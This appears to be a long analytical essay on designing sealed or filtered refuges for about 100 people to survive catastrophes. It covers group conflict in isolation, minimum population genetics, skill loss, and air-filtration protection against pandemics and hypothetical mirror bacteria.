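Nine people were about to spend the winter of 2025 at SANAE IV, South Africa's Antarctic station, when one of the men assaulted the team leader. The country's environment department learned of the assault on 27 February. In mid-March the *Sunday Times* of Johannesburg published an email from a team member who accused the man of assault and of making a death threat, and who feared being his next victim.

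The department confirmed the assault and said it was investigating an allegation of sexual harassment, but denied reports of a sexual assault. Dion George, the minister, said the dispute had begun over a weather-dependent task that required a schedule change. The man apologised in writing and agreed to further psychological evaluation. Specialists in South Africa kept in regular contact with the team, and the department left all nine members at the station. Everyone had passed background checks and a psychological assessment before departure.

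Violence this serious seems uncommon in Antarctica, although most incidents probably never reach the press. Harassment is much more widespread. In a 2022 report for NSF, 59 percent of the women who responded said they had experienced sexual harassment or assault in the American programme.

The team at SANAE IV could appeal to an employer, and a court could hear the case later. A refuge would need its own way to investigate complaints, protect victims and restrain an offender, who might have skills that everybody needs. A refuge with 100 residents could at least keep two people apart, which is nearly impossible in a group of nine.

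### How refuge residents would differ

The volunteers in these studies were mostly healthy adults who had passed some selection, wanted to be there and knew roughly when they would go home. Jebari would draft people by lot, so some would be unwilling from the start, and a catastrophe could keep them inside for decades. The surprise extension in Lunar Palace 1, one of the few deliberate tests of an uncertain end date, lengthened a stay by only about 5 percent.

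The freedom to leave also makes the results look better. If someone quits on day 63 over a conflict, the rest of that conflict never enters the data. A crew member who becomes seriously ill may be flown out, as happened to two people early in the Concordia study by Cantisani and colleagues. A refuge would have to keep people inside even if they wanted to quit or were seriously ill.

Most residents would also be grieving. Marie Lundorff and colleagues estimated in 2017 that about one in ten bereaved adults develops prolonged grief disorder, in which intense grief disrupts daily life for many months. Later research led by Manik Djelantik put the rate at about one in two after disasters, killings and other unnatural deaths. If these rates held in a refuge of 100 adults, there would be about 10 cases at the lower rate and 50 at the higher, compared with about five psychiatric cases expected from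 polar experience. Nobody in Mars-500 or CHAPEA had lost almost everyone they knew, and none of the sealed missions included children.

Other differences favour a refuge. Among 100 people, a resident has more choice of friends and can avoid an enemy. Cutting off the outside world would also remove a source of trouble, judging by the complaints about mission control in Mars-500 and the power struggle outside Biosphere 2. Private rooms would help too, and in a refuge dug into rock they would mostly require extra digging.

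Selection could remove some of the risk. A refuge that chose its residents could confine candidates together for several months, replace those who coped badly and let the rest practise settling disputes. It could not screen children born inside, and strict selection is hard to reconcile with a fair lottery or with admitting whole families. The team at SANAE IV also shows that people who pass an individual assessment can still function badly as a group.

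### Does danger bind a group?

Simulated missions may exaggerate how badly people would behave in a real emergency, because their crews face boredom without much danger. Disaster researchers have found for decades that survivors usually help one another instead of panicking or looting. For a 2009 study, John Drury, Chris Cocking and Steve Reicher interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies. Many described feeling united with the other survivors, and those who felt this most strongly reported more help between strangers.

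Most emergencies that trap a group of people end within hours or days. The 33 men trapped in Chile's San José mine in 2010 were underground for 69 days. For the first 17, they had no contact with the surface and could not be sure that rescuers were looking in the right place. They had not been selected for isolation. Some raided the emergency food in the first hours, but the group then rationed it to a few mouthfuls every second day and voted on important decisions. All 33 survived. Several of their worst quarrels came after rescuers had reached them with food, when they began to argue about fame and money.

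Shipwrecks provide longer examples with more varied outcomes. In 1864 two ships were wrecked at opposite ends of one of the Auckland Islands, south of New Zealand. The five men of the *Grafton* elected a leader, reserved the right to vote him out, built a hut and taught each other in the evenings. All five were still alive about twenty months later, when three of them sailed for help in a boat they had rebuilt. Nineteen men from the *Invercauld* reached the shore but soon split up, and only three were alive when a ship found them a year later. The comparison is imperfect because the *Grafton*'s crew could salvage tools and materials from their wreck, while the *Invercauld*'s crew landed with almost nothing.

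Danger can also turn a group against itself. After the Dutch ship *Batavia* struck a reef off Australia in 1629, a small band of survivors murdered more than 100 of the others, partly to make the supplies last. Groups of castaways that died out left few accounts, so the surviving stories probably make cooperation look more successful than it was. Shared danger seems to bind people most reliably when they have a common task and expect a fair share of the remaining supplies. Before a refuge closes, its members could agree on rules for rationing and for replacing a leader, while anyone who objects can still leave.

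## How many people a lasting refuge needs

Jebari proposes a refuge of 150 people, and Hanson uses 100 as a reference point. Other published minimums for an isolated human group range from 22 to 44,000, mostly because they are meant to guard against different dangers. Inbreeding can damage a group's health over several generations. A run of early deaths, or of sons and no daughters, can end the group sooner. A group can also lose the skills it needs to plant its fields or keep its machines working, which in a sealed habitat could kill everyone within days.

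### Inbreeding

Most people carry a few harmful gene variants that do little damage as long as the person's other copy of the gene works. Children of relatives are more likely to inherit the same faulty variant from both parents. In a small closed group everyone eventually becomes related, however carefully people choose their partners.

Geneticists track this through heterozygosity $H$, the chance that two copies of a gene drawn at random from the population differ. After $t$ generations,

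$$\frac{H_t}{H_0} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{2N_e}\right)^t = 1 - F$$

The effective population size $N_e$ is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one. The inbreeding coefficient $F$ is the chance that a person's two copies of a gene descend from the same ancestral copy. It is 6.25 percent for a child of first cousins and 25 percent for a child of full siblings.

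| Effective size | Diversity left after 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (the Biosphere 2 crew) | 72% | 52% |
| 30 | 92% | 85% |
| 50 | 95% | 90% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% |
| 500 | 99.5% | 99% |

The effective size is usually well below the headcount, because children and old people don't reproduce and some adults have far more children than others. Mergeay, Gargiulo and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring*, recall a breed of nearly 700 horses with an effective size of about two dozen, because a few popular stallions fathered most of the foals. An unequal number of women and men has a similar effect:

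$$N_e \approx \frac{4N_fN_m}{N_f+N_m}$$

A group of 90 men and 10 women has an effective population size of only 36. Existing bunkers and submarines may have a similar imbalance between men and women. Beckstead notes that Mount Weather, an American government bunker, began as an all-male facility.

*What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?* (Allendorf, Hössjer and Ryman, 2024) cites a median effective size of about 30 percent of the headcount for species other than marine fish. The anthropologist Cameron Smith assumes 58 percent for a screened human crew. At these ratios, a refuge of 100 people would have an effective size of perhaps 30 to 60.

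Heterozygosity is also a poor measure of the loss of rare variants. A variant with frequency $p$ is absent from a group of $N$ founders with probability $(1-p)^{2N}$. A variant with a frequency of 1 percent therefore has a 13 percent chance of being absent from 100 founders and an 85 percent chance of being absent from eight. Such losses matter most for genes that help fight disease, which often have dozens of variants. Allendorf and colleagues give the example of 50 pairs of penguins with 45 variants of one such gene. Any two birds would be expected to keep 75 percent of the heterozygosity but could carry at most four of the variants.

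All these losses depend on the group staying small. Suppose a refuge closes for thirty years, or about one generation, and its population then leaves and grows by 2 percent a year. If its effective size starts at 50, the population loses only about 2.4 percent of its heterozygosity in total, because each new generation loses less than the one before. A refuge that holds its population at 100 for ten generations loses about four times as much.

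### The 50/500 rule

The geneticist Ian Franklin proposed in 1980 that a population needs an effective size of at least 50 in the short term and 500 in the long term, and conservation biologists often use this as a rule of thumb. Jamieson and Allendorf (2012), in *How does the 50/500 rule apply to MVPs?*, explain where the numbers come from. Animal breeders had found that selection could not make up for the damage when inbreeding rose by 2 to 3 percent a generation. Franklin set a limit of 1 percent to be safe, and $1/(2N_e) = 0.01$ gives an effective size of 50. The 500 figure is the size at which new mutations replace the genetic variation lost by chance. Franklin calculated it from the mutation rate for the number of bristles on a fruit fly's abdomen.

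In *Genetics in conservation management*, Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014) propose doubling both numbers. A lethal equivalent is a set of harmful variants that would together cause one death if an animal inherited them from both parents. Wild animals carry about 12 lethal equivalents each, and their fitness (survival and reproduction combined) falls as $e^{-6F}$, where $F$ is the inbreeding coefficient. Five generations at an effective size of 50 raise $F$ to about 5 percent, which reduces fitness by 26 percent. Keeping the loss to 10 percent takes an effective size of 142. Frankham and colleagues settle on 100, partly because natural selection removes some harmful variants as inbreeding exposes them.

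Jamieson and Allendorf had argued two years earlier that genetics alone can't set a minimum population. In the 1960s, rats reached the last island with South Island saddlebacks, a New Zealand bird, and conservationists moved 36 survivors to two rat-free islands. Their descendants now number over 2,000, despite little genetic diversity. The much more diverse mainland population had died out decades earlier because of predators. The number 500 also applies to a whole connected population, so several refuges of 100 people each could meet the long-term standard if their descendants later intermarried.

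Humans seem to suffer less from inbreeding than the wild animals in Frankham's formula. In 2010 Alan Bittles and Michael Black estimated that the death rate before adulthood was about 3.5 percentage points higher among first cousins' children. At that rate, inbreeding over five generations at an effective size of 50 would kill about 3 percent of children before adulthood. This estimate excludes infertility and disability, and the harm varies between populations. *Mortality, morbidity and educational outcomes in children of consanguineous parents* reports that first cousins' children in the English city of Bradford had 2.8 times the odds of dying by age ten and nearly twice the odds of learning difficulties. *Cross-cousin marriage among Tsimane forager–horticulturalists during demographic transition and market integration* finds no clear effect on survival to age five among the Tsimane of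 Bolivia. *Fitness consequences of cousin marriage* (Dalzero, Ross and Lukas, 2022) finds lower child survival among the Dogon of Mali and the old European nobility.

Repeated marriage between close relatives is much more dangerous. The Spanish Habsburgs married cousins and nieces for generations, and *The Role of Inbreeding in the Extinction of a European Royal Dynasty* shows that their more inbred children were less likely to reach age ten. The line ended in 1700 with Charles II, who was about as inbred as a child of siblings.

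### Bad luck with births and deaths

Chance threatens very small groups before inbreeding does. If four couples have eight children in total, there is a 29 percent chance that at least six are of the same sex. The chance that at least 75 of 100 children are of the same sex is below one in a million.

A simple model shows how quickly numbers help. Suppose each woman has on average $m$ daughters who reach adulthood, and the actual number varies at random (a Poisson distribution). The chance $q$ that one woman's female line eventually dies out solves

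$$q = e^{m(q-1)}$$

and for $k$ women the chance that all their lines die out is $q^k$. With $m = 1.1$, a slowly growing population, $q$ is 0.82. Four women, as in Biosphere 2, would have a 46 percent chance of leaving no descendants in the long run. For ten women the chance is 14 percent, and for fifty it is about one in 16,000. If $m$ is below one, every group dies out, whatever its size.

In *Computing the minimal crew*, Marin and Beluffi (2018) simulated a 6,300-year voyage to another star. They first tried a fixed rule of two children per woman, based on a proposal by the anthropologist John Moore. A crew of 150 died out about a tenth of the way through, and one of 14,000 died out by about year 1300 of the voyage. Two children per woman are too few because some women are infertile and some children die young. Restricting births to mothers aged 35 to 40 also led to extinction, but allowing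 births from 33 to 40 was enough to prevent it.

### Why the published minimums differ

| Estimate | Minimum | Period | What the group must manage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars colony model in Live Science | 22 | 28 years | Keep at least 10 people alive, with supplies from Earth |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | 6,300 years | Avoid having children with relatives |
| Salotti | 110 | Indefinite | Do all the work of survival on Mars |
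| Moore | 150–180 | About 200 years | Keep a crew of young couples going, with late births |
| Smith | 14,000–44,000 | About 150 years | Stay healthy through at least one severe catastrophe |

Marin and Beluffi reach 98 by adjusting births every year. Women have three children on average until the ship is at 90 percent of its capacity, then nobody may conceive until someone dies. The program also forbids any inbreeding. With 25 couples, about half the voyages failed because people ran out of permitted partners. With 34 couples 94 to 98 percent succeeded, and with 49 couples all 100 did. (A hundred successes still leave room for a failure rate of up to 3 percent.)

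A refuge with room for only 98 people would not meet these conditions, because the simulated ship has room for 500 and its crew soon grows to about 450. The program's ban on inbreeding presumably ignores distant kinship, since 175 generations would bring $F$ to about 18 percent even if all 450 people counted towards the effective size. Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit because they leave out mutation, selection and genetic drift. *World ships* (2020) still describes the approach as more realistic than assuming random mating, because people who deliberately avoid relatives can manage with a smaller group. Marin's earlier simulation of Moore's plan, in *HERITAGE* (2017), ended after 200 years with a crew about a third of its original size, a fifth of them inbred to some degree.

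Smith's estimate, in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014), is much higher than Marin and Beluffi's 98 because it includes a margin for disaster. The recommended crew of 40,000 has an effective size of 23,400, but an effective size of 500 would lose only 0.5 percent of its diversity over five generations. *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet?* quotes Smith asking whether people want "to just squeak by". A catastrophe that killed 99 percent of the crew would leave 400 people out of 40,000, but only one out of 98. The disaster in Marin and Beluffi's model kills only 30 percent and strikes in year 2500, when the ship is full.

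The two Mars estimates concern work. In Live Science's *Just 22 people are needed to colonize Mars*, Jean-Marc Salotti, an astronautics researcher in Bordeaux, objects that 22 people could not run an autonomous colony. Salotti had earlier calculated a minimum of 110 by comparing the working hours needed for survival with the hours people have. A larger group needs less work per person because people share equipment and specialise. Salotti guesses that, compared with one person living alone, each person in a group of 100 needs to do a twenty-fifth as much work to supply oxygen and a quarter as much to build a habitat. At 110 people, half of all working time goes to childcare, health care, meals and other social activities.

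The result is sensitive to such guesses and seems to contain an error. Salotti allows ten hours a day for sleep, meals, hygiene and rest, and counts a quarter of the people as unproductive. That leaves 44 percent of everyone's time for work, but Salotti uses 31 percent, apparently by taking three quarters of the ten hours instead of the remaining fourteen. If work per person falls with the square root of group size, correcting this would lower the minimum from 110 to about 56. The calculation also leaves out skills, so a group of 56 could have enough working hours but lack a surgeon, for example.

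### Frozen sperm and embryos

Hanson suggests that a sperm bank might greatly reduce the number of people a refuge needs, "perhaps down to a single fertile female". Beckstead reports that Vivos, a company that sells places in private shelters, planned to store sperm and eggs.

Stored sperm would help a small group maintain much more genetic diversity. A group of 50 women and 50 men has an effective population size of about 100. If the women used sperm from 1,000 donors instead, it would be about 190. The limit is four times the number of women, so with one woman it could never exceed four. Allendorf and colleagues describe a comparable case in which a single pine left standing had over 5,000 seeds, pollinated by 500 other trees. Its offspring lose 12.5 percent of the heterozygosity but keep nearly all the variants. A woman might have only six children, but her daughters and granddaughters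 could keep using the sperm bank. Frozen embryos would remove the limit because they carry genes from two outsiders.

Sperm and embryos can be stored frozen for at least a few decades. In 2025 a baby was born in Ohio from an embryo frozen more than thirty years earlier. The samples take up little space but need liquid nitrogen, which a refuge would have to make or regularly replenish. Inseminating a woman with thawed sperm is simple, but transferring an embryo takes more skill and equipment. With either technique, a refuge would still need adults to carry, feed and teach every child. If no one outside had survived and the refuge had only one fertile woman, a difficult birth could end the human species.

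### Islands with few founders

Real communities have grown from fewer people than most models allow. According to *‘Mutiny on the Bounty’*, a pedigree of about 5,700 people on Norfolk Island goes back to nine European sailors and twelve Tahitian women, though later settlers also joined. The sailors were mutineers who landed on Pitcairn, a remote Pacific island, in 1790 with the women and six Polynesian men. Within ten years most of the men had killed one another, and only one was left, with about ten women and two dozen children. The population then grew by about 3 percent a year, passing 190 by 1856, when the whole community moved to Norfolk because Pitcairn had become too crowded.

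Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, had seven founders after 1812, according to *Cysteinyl Leukotrienes Pathway Genes, Atopic Asthma and Drug Response*. More than one had asthma, and researchers later found it in 36 percent of the islanders, while the rate elsewhere is rarely above 10 percent. Migraine affects 26 percent of people in a Norfolk Island sample, about twice the usual rate (*Variants in the human potassium channel gene (KCNN3) are associated with migraine*). *The Genetic Population Structure of Robinson Crusoe Island, Chile* reports a language disorder in about one in three of the island's children. A few founders can thus pass on a disorder to much of a population, and the population can still grow. Genetic screening before a refuge closed could remove some of this risk.

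Hanson and Matheny both cite estimates that about 70 people founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas, but neither estimate shows that 70 people of both sexes are enough to found a lasting population. The Polynesian estimate comes from DNA that only mothers pass on, and refers to about 70 women among the first settlers of New Zealand. The American estimate is an effective population size, so the actual group was probably larger.

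Other small communities failed or shrank. Before the mutineers came, Polynesians lived for centuries on Pitcairn and nearby Henderson Island, using stone and shell traded from Mangareva, several hundred kilometres away. The trade stopped around 1450, and both islands were empty when Europeans reached them. Nobody knows whether the last inhabitants died or left. Tristan da Cunha lost most of its adult men in 1885, when a boat carrying 15 of them sank. The community survived, but many families later left. In 1930, the last 36 residents of St Kilda, off Scotland, asked the government to move them to the mainland because too few able-bodied people remained to do the work.

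Pitcairn naturally provided its islanders with air, rain, soil, fish and seabirds, and for a while the island had room for more people. Passing ships brought tools, medicine and new spouses, and took away those who wanted to leave. The women could raise their children on yams and fish after most of the men had died. In a sealed refuge, losing that many adults might leave nobody who could repair the air system.

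### Having children inside

Nobody has given birth or raised a child in a sealed habitat. In a refuge that closes for ten years, residents could postpone births, since a woman who enters at 25 would leave at 35. After thirty years, she would be 55. A refuge designed for Jebari's longest stays must therefore raise children inside. Even if it stored eggs or embryos, the women young enough to carry them would have grown up there.

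If the 50 women in a refuge of 100 had just over two children each, the group would have about 105 births in thirty years. At Pitcairn's rate of growth, it would reach about 240 people. A sealed refuge would need to be able to supply 2.4 times as much air, food and water as its founders needed, or strictly limit births. Marin and Beluffi's program stops couples from conceiving when the ship is nearly full, but real couples might refuse. Limits that are too strict are also dangerous, as the simulated crew of 14,000 showed. The first pregnancies would also test whether the refuge's air and diet were safe for pregnant women and their children.

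### Foragers, farmers and technicians

Hanson argues that 100 people can't support an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one. A nuclear engineer's skills are almost useless without mines, factories and power grids. Machines would soon break down, and most books would describe techniques that nobody could use. The survivors might have to hunt and gather until they were numerous enough to farm, and farm until they were numerous enough for industry. Hanson would therefore populate a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, and include their tools. They would take turns in the refuge and otherwise live in a protected region, practising simple ways of life to keep their skills fresh.

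Hanson thinks recovery would take up to twenty thousand years, based partly on early farming populations, which doubled about once every thousand years. People on an empty planet might multiply far faster. At 1 percent growth a year, a third of Pitcairn's rate, 100 people would become eight billion in about 1,800 years. Pitcairn is also evidence against the doubt about farming, since fewer than forty people grew their own food there. But they had brought plants, animals and iron tools, and the Tahitian women already knew how to live on a Pacific island.

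Small groups can lose even simple skills. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people among the Inughuit of northwest Greenland, a group of perhaps 200. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows, and the group relearned these skills only when other Inuit arrived from Baffin Island about forty years later. Written instructions might have helped, but a refuge would have no neighbours to relearn from.

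While a sealed habitat is closed, it needs people who can maintain pumps, power supplies, electronics and water systems, grow crops under lamps, and treat the sick. Hanson's foragers would be of little use. Suppose the habitat depends on 20 such skills, and each adult has a 30 percent chance of dying or becoming unable to work within thirty years. With two people trained in each skill and no new training, the chance of losing at least one skill entirely is 85 percent. With four people trained in each, it is 15 percent, and 40 adults could provide that coverage if each learned two skills. Constant teaching would improve the odds, but it would take time from the same people, and repairs would still require spare parts.

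The two kinds of resident compete least for places in a simple refuge. With stored food, a well and filtered outside air, a few technicians could keep the refuge running, and most places could go to people who know how to farm, fish and deliver babies. A sealed refuge that grows its own food would have to either hold considerably more than 100 people or teach outdoor farming, fishing and similar skills to its technicians, who would have no fields or sea to practise on.

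## Keeping a biological hazard outside

A refuge against disease can draw in filtered outside air instead of recycling its own, because the air outside still holds plenty of oxygen during a pandemic. If fans keep the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, air flows out through every crack and carries carbon dioxide with it. This design avoids the imbalance that lowered Biosphere 2's oxygen and needs far fewer machines, but the refuge still needs food, water, power and a safe way for people to enter.

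The US government guidance *CBR Threat protection* (2020) calls this kind of room a Class 1 safe room. A Class 2 room also filters its air but has little or no extra pressure, so contaminated air can seep in. How each room works doesn't depend on whether a pathogen came from nature, a laboratory or someone using AI.

### A filtered shelter for 100 people

The carbon dioxide that people exhale determines how much air they need. If each person gives off $G$ cubic metres an hour, and $C_{in}$ and $C_{out}$ are the concentrations inside and outside, the required flow per person is

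$$Q = \frac{G}{C_{in} - C_{out}}$$

A person who exhales 28 litres of carbon dioxide an hour needs about 26 cubic metres of outside air an hour to keep the indoor concentration within a limit of 1,500 ppm, if the concentration outside is 430 ppm. A group of 100 therefore needs about 2,600 cubic metres an hour. Pushing that much air through two stages of fine filters takes roughly 1.4 kilowatts, assuming a total resistance of 1,000 pascals and a fan that is 50 percent efficient. Making oxygen for the same group by electrolysis would take about 23 kilowatts.

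The air first passes through a coarse filter that stops dust and insects, then through high-efficiency (HEPA) filters. Large particles run into the fibres, and very small ones wander into them. Particles of about 0.3 micrometres are the hardest to catch, and a HEPA filter must stop at least 99.97 percent of them. If two filters each pass one particle in 10,000 and work independently, together they pass

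$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8}$$

or one in 100 million. At the 99.97 percent minimum, two filters would pass about one in 11 million.

Clean air flows from the living quarters into an airlock and then outdoors. Stores and a deep well can supply food and water, since anything sealed in containers before the pathogen spreads should stay clean.

### RAND's three scenarios

Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) at the American research organisation RAND asked whether equipment such as masks and filters could keep the United States running through three near-worst-case outbreaks in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*. For the "fast" scenario, in which a lethal airborne disease spreads rapidly from person to person, they recommend stockpiling reusable respirators and air cleaners for essential workers. For the "silent" scenario, in which the disease infects much of the population before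 anyone has symptoms, they recommend daily genetic sequencing of aircraft wastewater from ten airports and nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers.

A disease that spreads unnoticed could enter a permanently occupied refuge when its residents are replaced. Jebari proposed replacing them once a year. If the disease goes unnoticed for six months, there is a 50 percent chance that a replacement falls within that period. If 1 percent of the outside population is infected when the new residents arrive, and screening misses those infections, there is a 78 percent chance that at least one of 150 newcomers brings the disease in.

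The "saturating" scenario involves the pathogen that is hardest for buildings to keep out, one that multiplies in the environment until it is everywhere in outdoor air, in water and on surfaces. Patel and colleagues assume that it reaches a million particles per cubic metre of air within a year, with an average of 10,000 during that year. They also assume that inhaling a single particle causes infection, that every infection is fatal, and that people and governments respond almost perfectly. They aren't confident that such a pathogen is biologically possible, and chose the extreme values as a safety margin.

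A person who breathes one cubic metre an hour would inhale about 88 million particles in that first year. Keeping the average below one takes a protection factor (the concentration outside divided by the concentration a person breathes) of roughly

$$10^4 \times 1 \times 8{,}760 \approx 10^8$$

The aim was to keep more than half of essential workers healthy. Under the study's assumptions, a factor of exactly 100 million falls slightly short of that aim, because the average worker would inhale 0.88 particles. If these arrive at random, 58 percent of workers would inhale at least one.

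A refuge would need much better odds. A 99 percent chance that none of 100 residents inhales a particle in the first year requires a factor of nearly a trillion ($10^{12}$). Each later year, at the full outdoor concentration, would require a hundred times the first-year factor.

In theory, the study's most protective design reaches the first of these figures. People work in respirators inside a sealed warehouse with two HEPA filters in series, and eat and sleep in pressurised tents within it that have another filter. The calculated protection factor inside the tents is 4 trillion, assuming no air leaks in.

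Going outdoors is a greater problem. Patel and colleagues put the protection factor needed for four hours a day outside at nearly 44 million, though their formula gives about 15 million. No filtering respirator comes close to either figure. In a suit rated at 50,000, a worker would inhale a particle every five hours on average, even at the first year's lower concentration. Patel and colleagues suggest a gas-tight suit with its own air supply but had no estimate of how well one performs in practice. A refuge with its own stores and power has an easier task in this respect than a country, which has to send people out to run power stations and deliver food, because the refuge can keep its doors shut.

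### Leaks, power cuts and doors

The study's formula for the air inside shows how much depends on the assumption of no leaks:

$$\frac{c_{in}}{c_{out}} = \frac{Q_S\,p + Q_L}{Q_S + Q_L + \lambda}$$

Here $Q_S$ is the filtered supply, $p$ the share of particles that pass the filters, $Q_L$ the unfiltered air that leaks in and $\lambda$ the cleaning by a filter that recirculates indoor air. All except $p$ are in air changes per hour. For a building of 1,000 cubic metres, with two HEPA stages and values of one for $Q_S$ and $\lambda$, the formula gives:

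| Unfiltered air leaking in per hour | Protection factor without a respirator |
|---|---|
| None | 200 million |
| 10 millilitres | 100 million |
| 1 litre | 2 million |
| 11 litres (Biosphere 2's upper bound of 10% a year) | 175,000 |
| 30 cubic metres (a very airtight house without extra pressure) | about 70 |

Two teaspoons of outside air leaking in each hour would halve the protection, and nobody can seal a building that well. The building's safety therefore depends on keeping the air pressure inside higher than outside. A gust of 46 kilometres an hour pushes on a wall with about 100 pascals, and if the extra pressure inside is lower than that, air can enter on the windward side. A tent inside a warehouse, or a room in rock, is much better protected from wind.

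A power cut removes the pressure altogether. If outside air carrying the pathogen at its full concentration replaces 1 percent of the indoor air before the fans restart, each cubic metre inside will hold 10,000 particles, and a person could inhale that many in an hour. A good half-mask respirator might cut this to 50, which is still fatal if one particle is enough to kill. The shelter needs a second fan and a battery that take over at once. Running a 1.4-kilowatt fan for a day takes about 34 kilowatt-hours, less than many electric cars store.

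People coming in are harder to make safe. A five-cubic-metre airlock full of outside air would contain five million particles. Each full change of well-mixed clean air removes about 63 percent of the remaining particles, so 20 changes reduce the expected number to about 0.01. Flushing removes few of the particles stuck to boots, hair or a sack of tools, so all of their surfaces need disinfectant.

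David Vetter, an American boy born in 1971 without a working immune system, lived in sterile plastic enclosures for twelve years. His carers sterilised his food, clothes and toys before passing them in. He died in 1984, after a bone-marrow transplant from his sister brought in a dormant virus that doctors had not detected. His case is good evidence that filtered air and strict routines can protect one person for years, though the air outside his enclosures was ordinary hospital and household air. It also shows that a hazard can enter in something people bring in on purpose.

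Patel and colleagues knew of no structure that anyone had tested to a factor of 100 million. They call for a research programme of about six months, costing tens of millions of dollars, followed by competing prototypes. The programme would check, among other things, whether the reduction factors of filters in series multiply. Ventilation engineers usually assume they do, but experiments with plutonium dust at Los Alamos, an American nuclear laboratory, suggested in the 1970s that each extra filter is less effective than the one before. Supporters of cheap shelters cite the same experiments as evidence of total reductions of ten to twelve orders of magnitude. Both readings can be right, because a third filter may remove a smaller share of particles than the first and still remove nearly everything that reaches it.

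### Shelters against mirror bacteria

The main candidate for a saturating pathogen is a mirror bacterium. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things mostly use only one of them. Mirror bacteria would use the other. Immune systems and microbial predators rely heavily on molecular shape, so they might fail to recognise or digest mirror bacteria. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that mirror life was still hypothetical in July 2026 and that scientists were urging one another not to create it.

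The most detailed low-cost shelter design is an inflatable plastic tent with an airlock and several filters in series, set up inside a garage, barn or warehouse. Its designers assume ten million bacteria per cubic metre of air, the level in severe dust storms. Four people would breathe in somewhat under a trillion bacteria a year, so limiting the chance that one gets through to 1 percent requires a reduction of about 14 orders of magnitude. The designers estimate that materials for six people, including food, water treatment and off-grid power, would cost about $46,000, or $7,700 per person, before labour.

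Tests so far cover much simpler setups. In a preliminary trial, researchers used tape and towels to reduce the hardest-to-filter particles in a room about thirtyfold. Another trial, which linked several particle counters to cover a wide enough range, found about 100,000 times fewer particles inside a small clean room than outside it. Biosecurity researchers hope to have instructions by the end of 2027 that let untrained households keep up a thousandfold reduction for a week. If the outdoor concentration matched RAND's first-year average, that would still leave ten particles per cubic metre indoors, and a person would inhale one about every six minutes. A thousandfold reduction would be enough only if people added other layers of protection, if the outdoor concentration were much lower, or if infection took many more particles, and nobody knows whether either of the last two conditions would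 hold.

Testing the whole shelter to confirm a reduction of 14 orders of magnitude is also impractical. Suppose testers surround an empty tent with ten million particles per cubic metre and sample 1.7 cubic metres of the air inside every hour. At a reduction of 100 million, their counter would register one particle about every six hours. At 14 orders of magnitude, it would register one about every 670 years. Denser test dust would shorten the wait, but not nearly enough. Engineers can test each filter separately and multiply the results, but this assumes that filters in series are independent, which is uncertain. The figure also doesn't account for a torn tent or a badly fitted seal.

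Some critics argue that shelters address the wrong part of the threat. A few existing antibiotics, such as trimethoprim and the sulfa drugs, don't depend on molecular handedness and might still cure infected people. Mirror bacteria might also grow slowly, because many natural nutrients would have the wrong form for them. The larger danger would then be the death of crops, livestock and wild plants, which would leave people who survived a year in a tent with no farms when they came out.

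This is a strong objection to a shelter stocked for a year or two. Such a shelter could still give survivors time to develop resistant crops or better drugs, but somebody would have to be well enough equipped to do that work. A refuge meant to outlast such a disaster on its own would have to grow its food indoors for as long as the bacteria persisted. Its occupants could still breathe filtered air, but lighting a farm for 100 people takes roughly a megawatt, and the refuge would also face all the other difficulties of long closure.

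A disease that spreads only between people is far easier to keep out. Outdoor air away from other people contains almost none of the pathogen, and the disease dies out once too few people are left to infect, unless it persists in animals or long-term carriers. A group with no visitors might not need air filters.

### How well distance has worked

Antarctica had no known COVID-19 cases until December 2020, when 36 people tested positive in an outbreak linked to Chile's General Bernardo O'Higgins base. Stations that had let nobody in over the winter had stayed free of the virus.

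In December 2021, COVID-19 reached Belgium's Princess Elisabeth station in Antarctica. Travellers had taken a test before leaving Belgium, then quarantined and taken more tests in Cape Town. Everyone at the station was vaccinated, but at least 16 of the 25 people there still caught it. In November 2022, an outbreak infected about a tenth of the nearly 1,000 people at McMurdo, and NSF paused most travel to the continent for two weeks. The Belgian case is the most worrying for a refuge because the organisers used nearly every precaution available and had only a few dozen people to screen.

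Stopping all arrivals doesn't remove pathogens already inside. In 1969, six of twelve men at a British Antarctic base caught colds after 17 weeks without outside contact. Researchers never identified the cause. The colds were harmless, but they suggest that a quarantine of a few weeks can miss a pathogen that persists in a person or on stored goods.

Islands have a better record than this might suggest. In 1918 American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine and kept the influenza pandemic out until 1920. Neighbouring Western Samoa let in a ship from Auckland and lost about a fifth of its people. During COVID-19, several Pacific states avoided any spread within their communities for about two years or more:

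- Kiribati held out until January 2022, when 36 of 54 passengers on its first flight after reopening tested positive, despite two weeks of quarantine before departure.
- Tonga held out until February 2022, when the virus spread as aid was arriving after a volcanic eruption.
- Tokelau, with about 1,500 people, reported its first cases in December 2022.

New Zealand received far more travellers, and Leah Grout and colleagues counted 10 failures of its quarantine system by mid-June 2021. They counted 22 in Australia, one of which led to about 800 deaths. New Zealand still stamped out most of its outbreaks until August 2021 by tracing contacts and restricting movement. An island can survive some failures at its border, but one infected person could be enough to kill everyone in a small shelter.

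These successes came under fairly easy conditions. Ships and aircraft kept bringing food, fuel and eventually vaccines, and few outsiders were desperate enough to land by force. A much deadlier disease would strengthen both the islanders' reasons to guard the border and outsiders' reasons to cross it.

### A defended island or a sealed habitat

Before COVID-19, the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked 20 island states as refuges from extreme pandemics. They considered only places with more than 250,000 people and scored them on features such as remoteness, food and energy supply, and social stability. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and Iceland, with the rest well behind.

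The pandemic supported the ranking's first two choices. Iceland, however, had widespread infection by March 2020 because travellers brought in the virus before the government restricted entry. The ranking measures how well a country could manage behind a closed border, not whether its leaders would close it in time. Tokelau, one of the places that stayed free of the virus longest, was far too small to be included.

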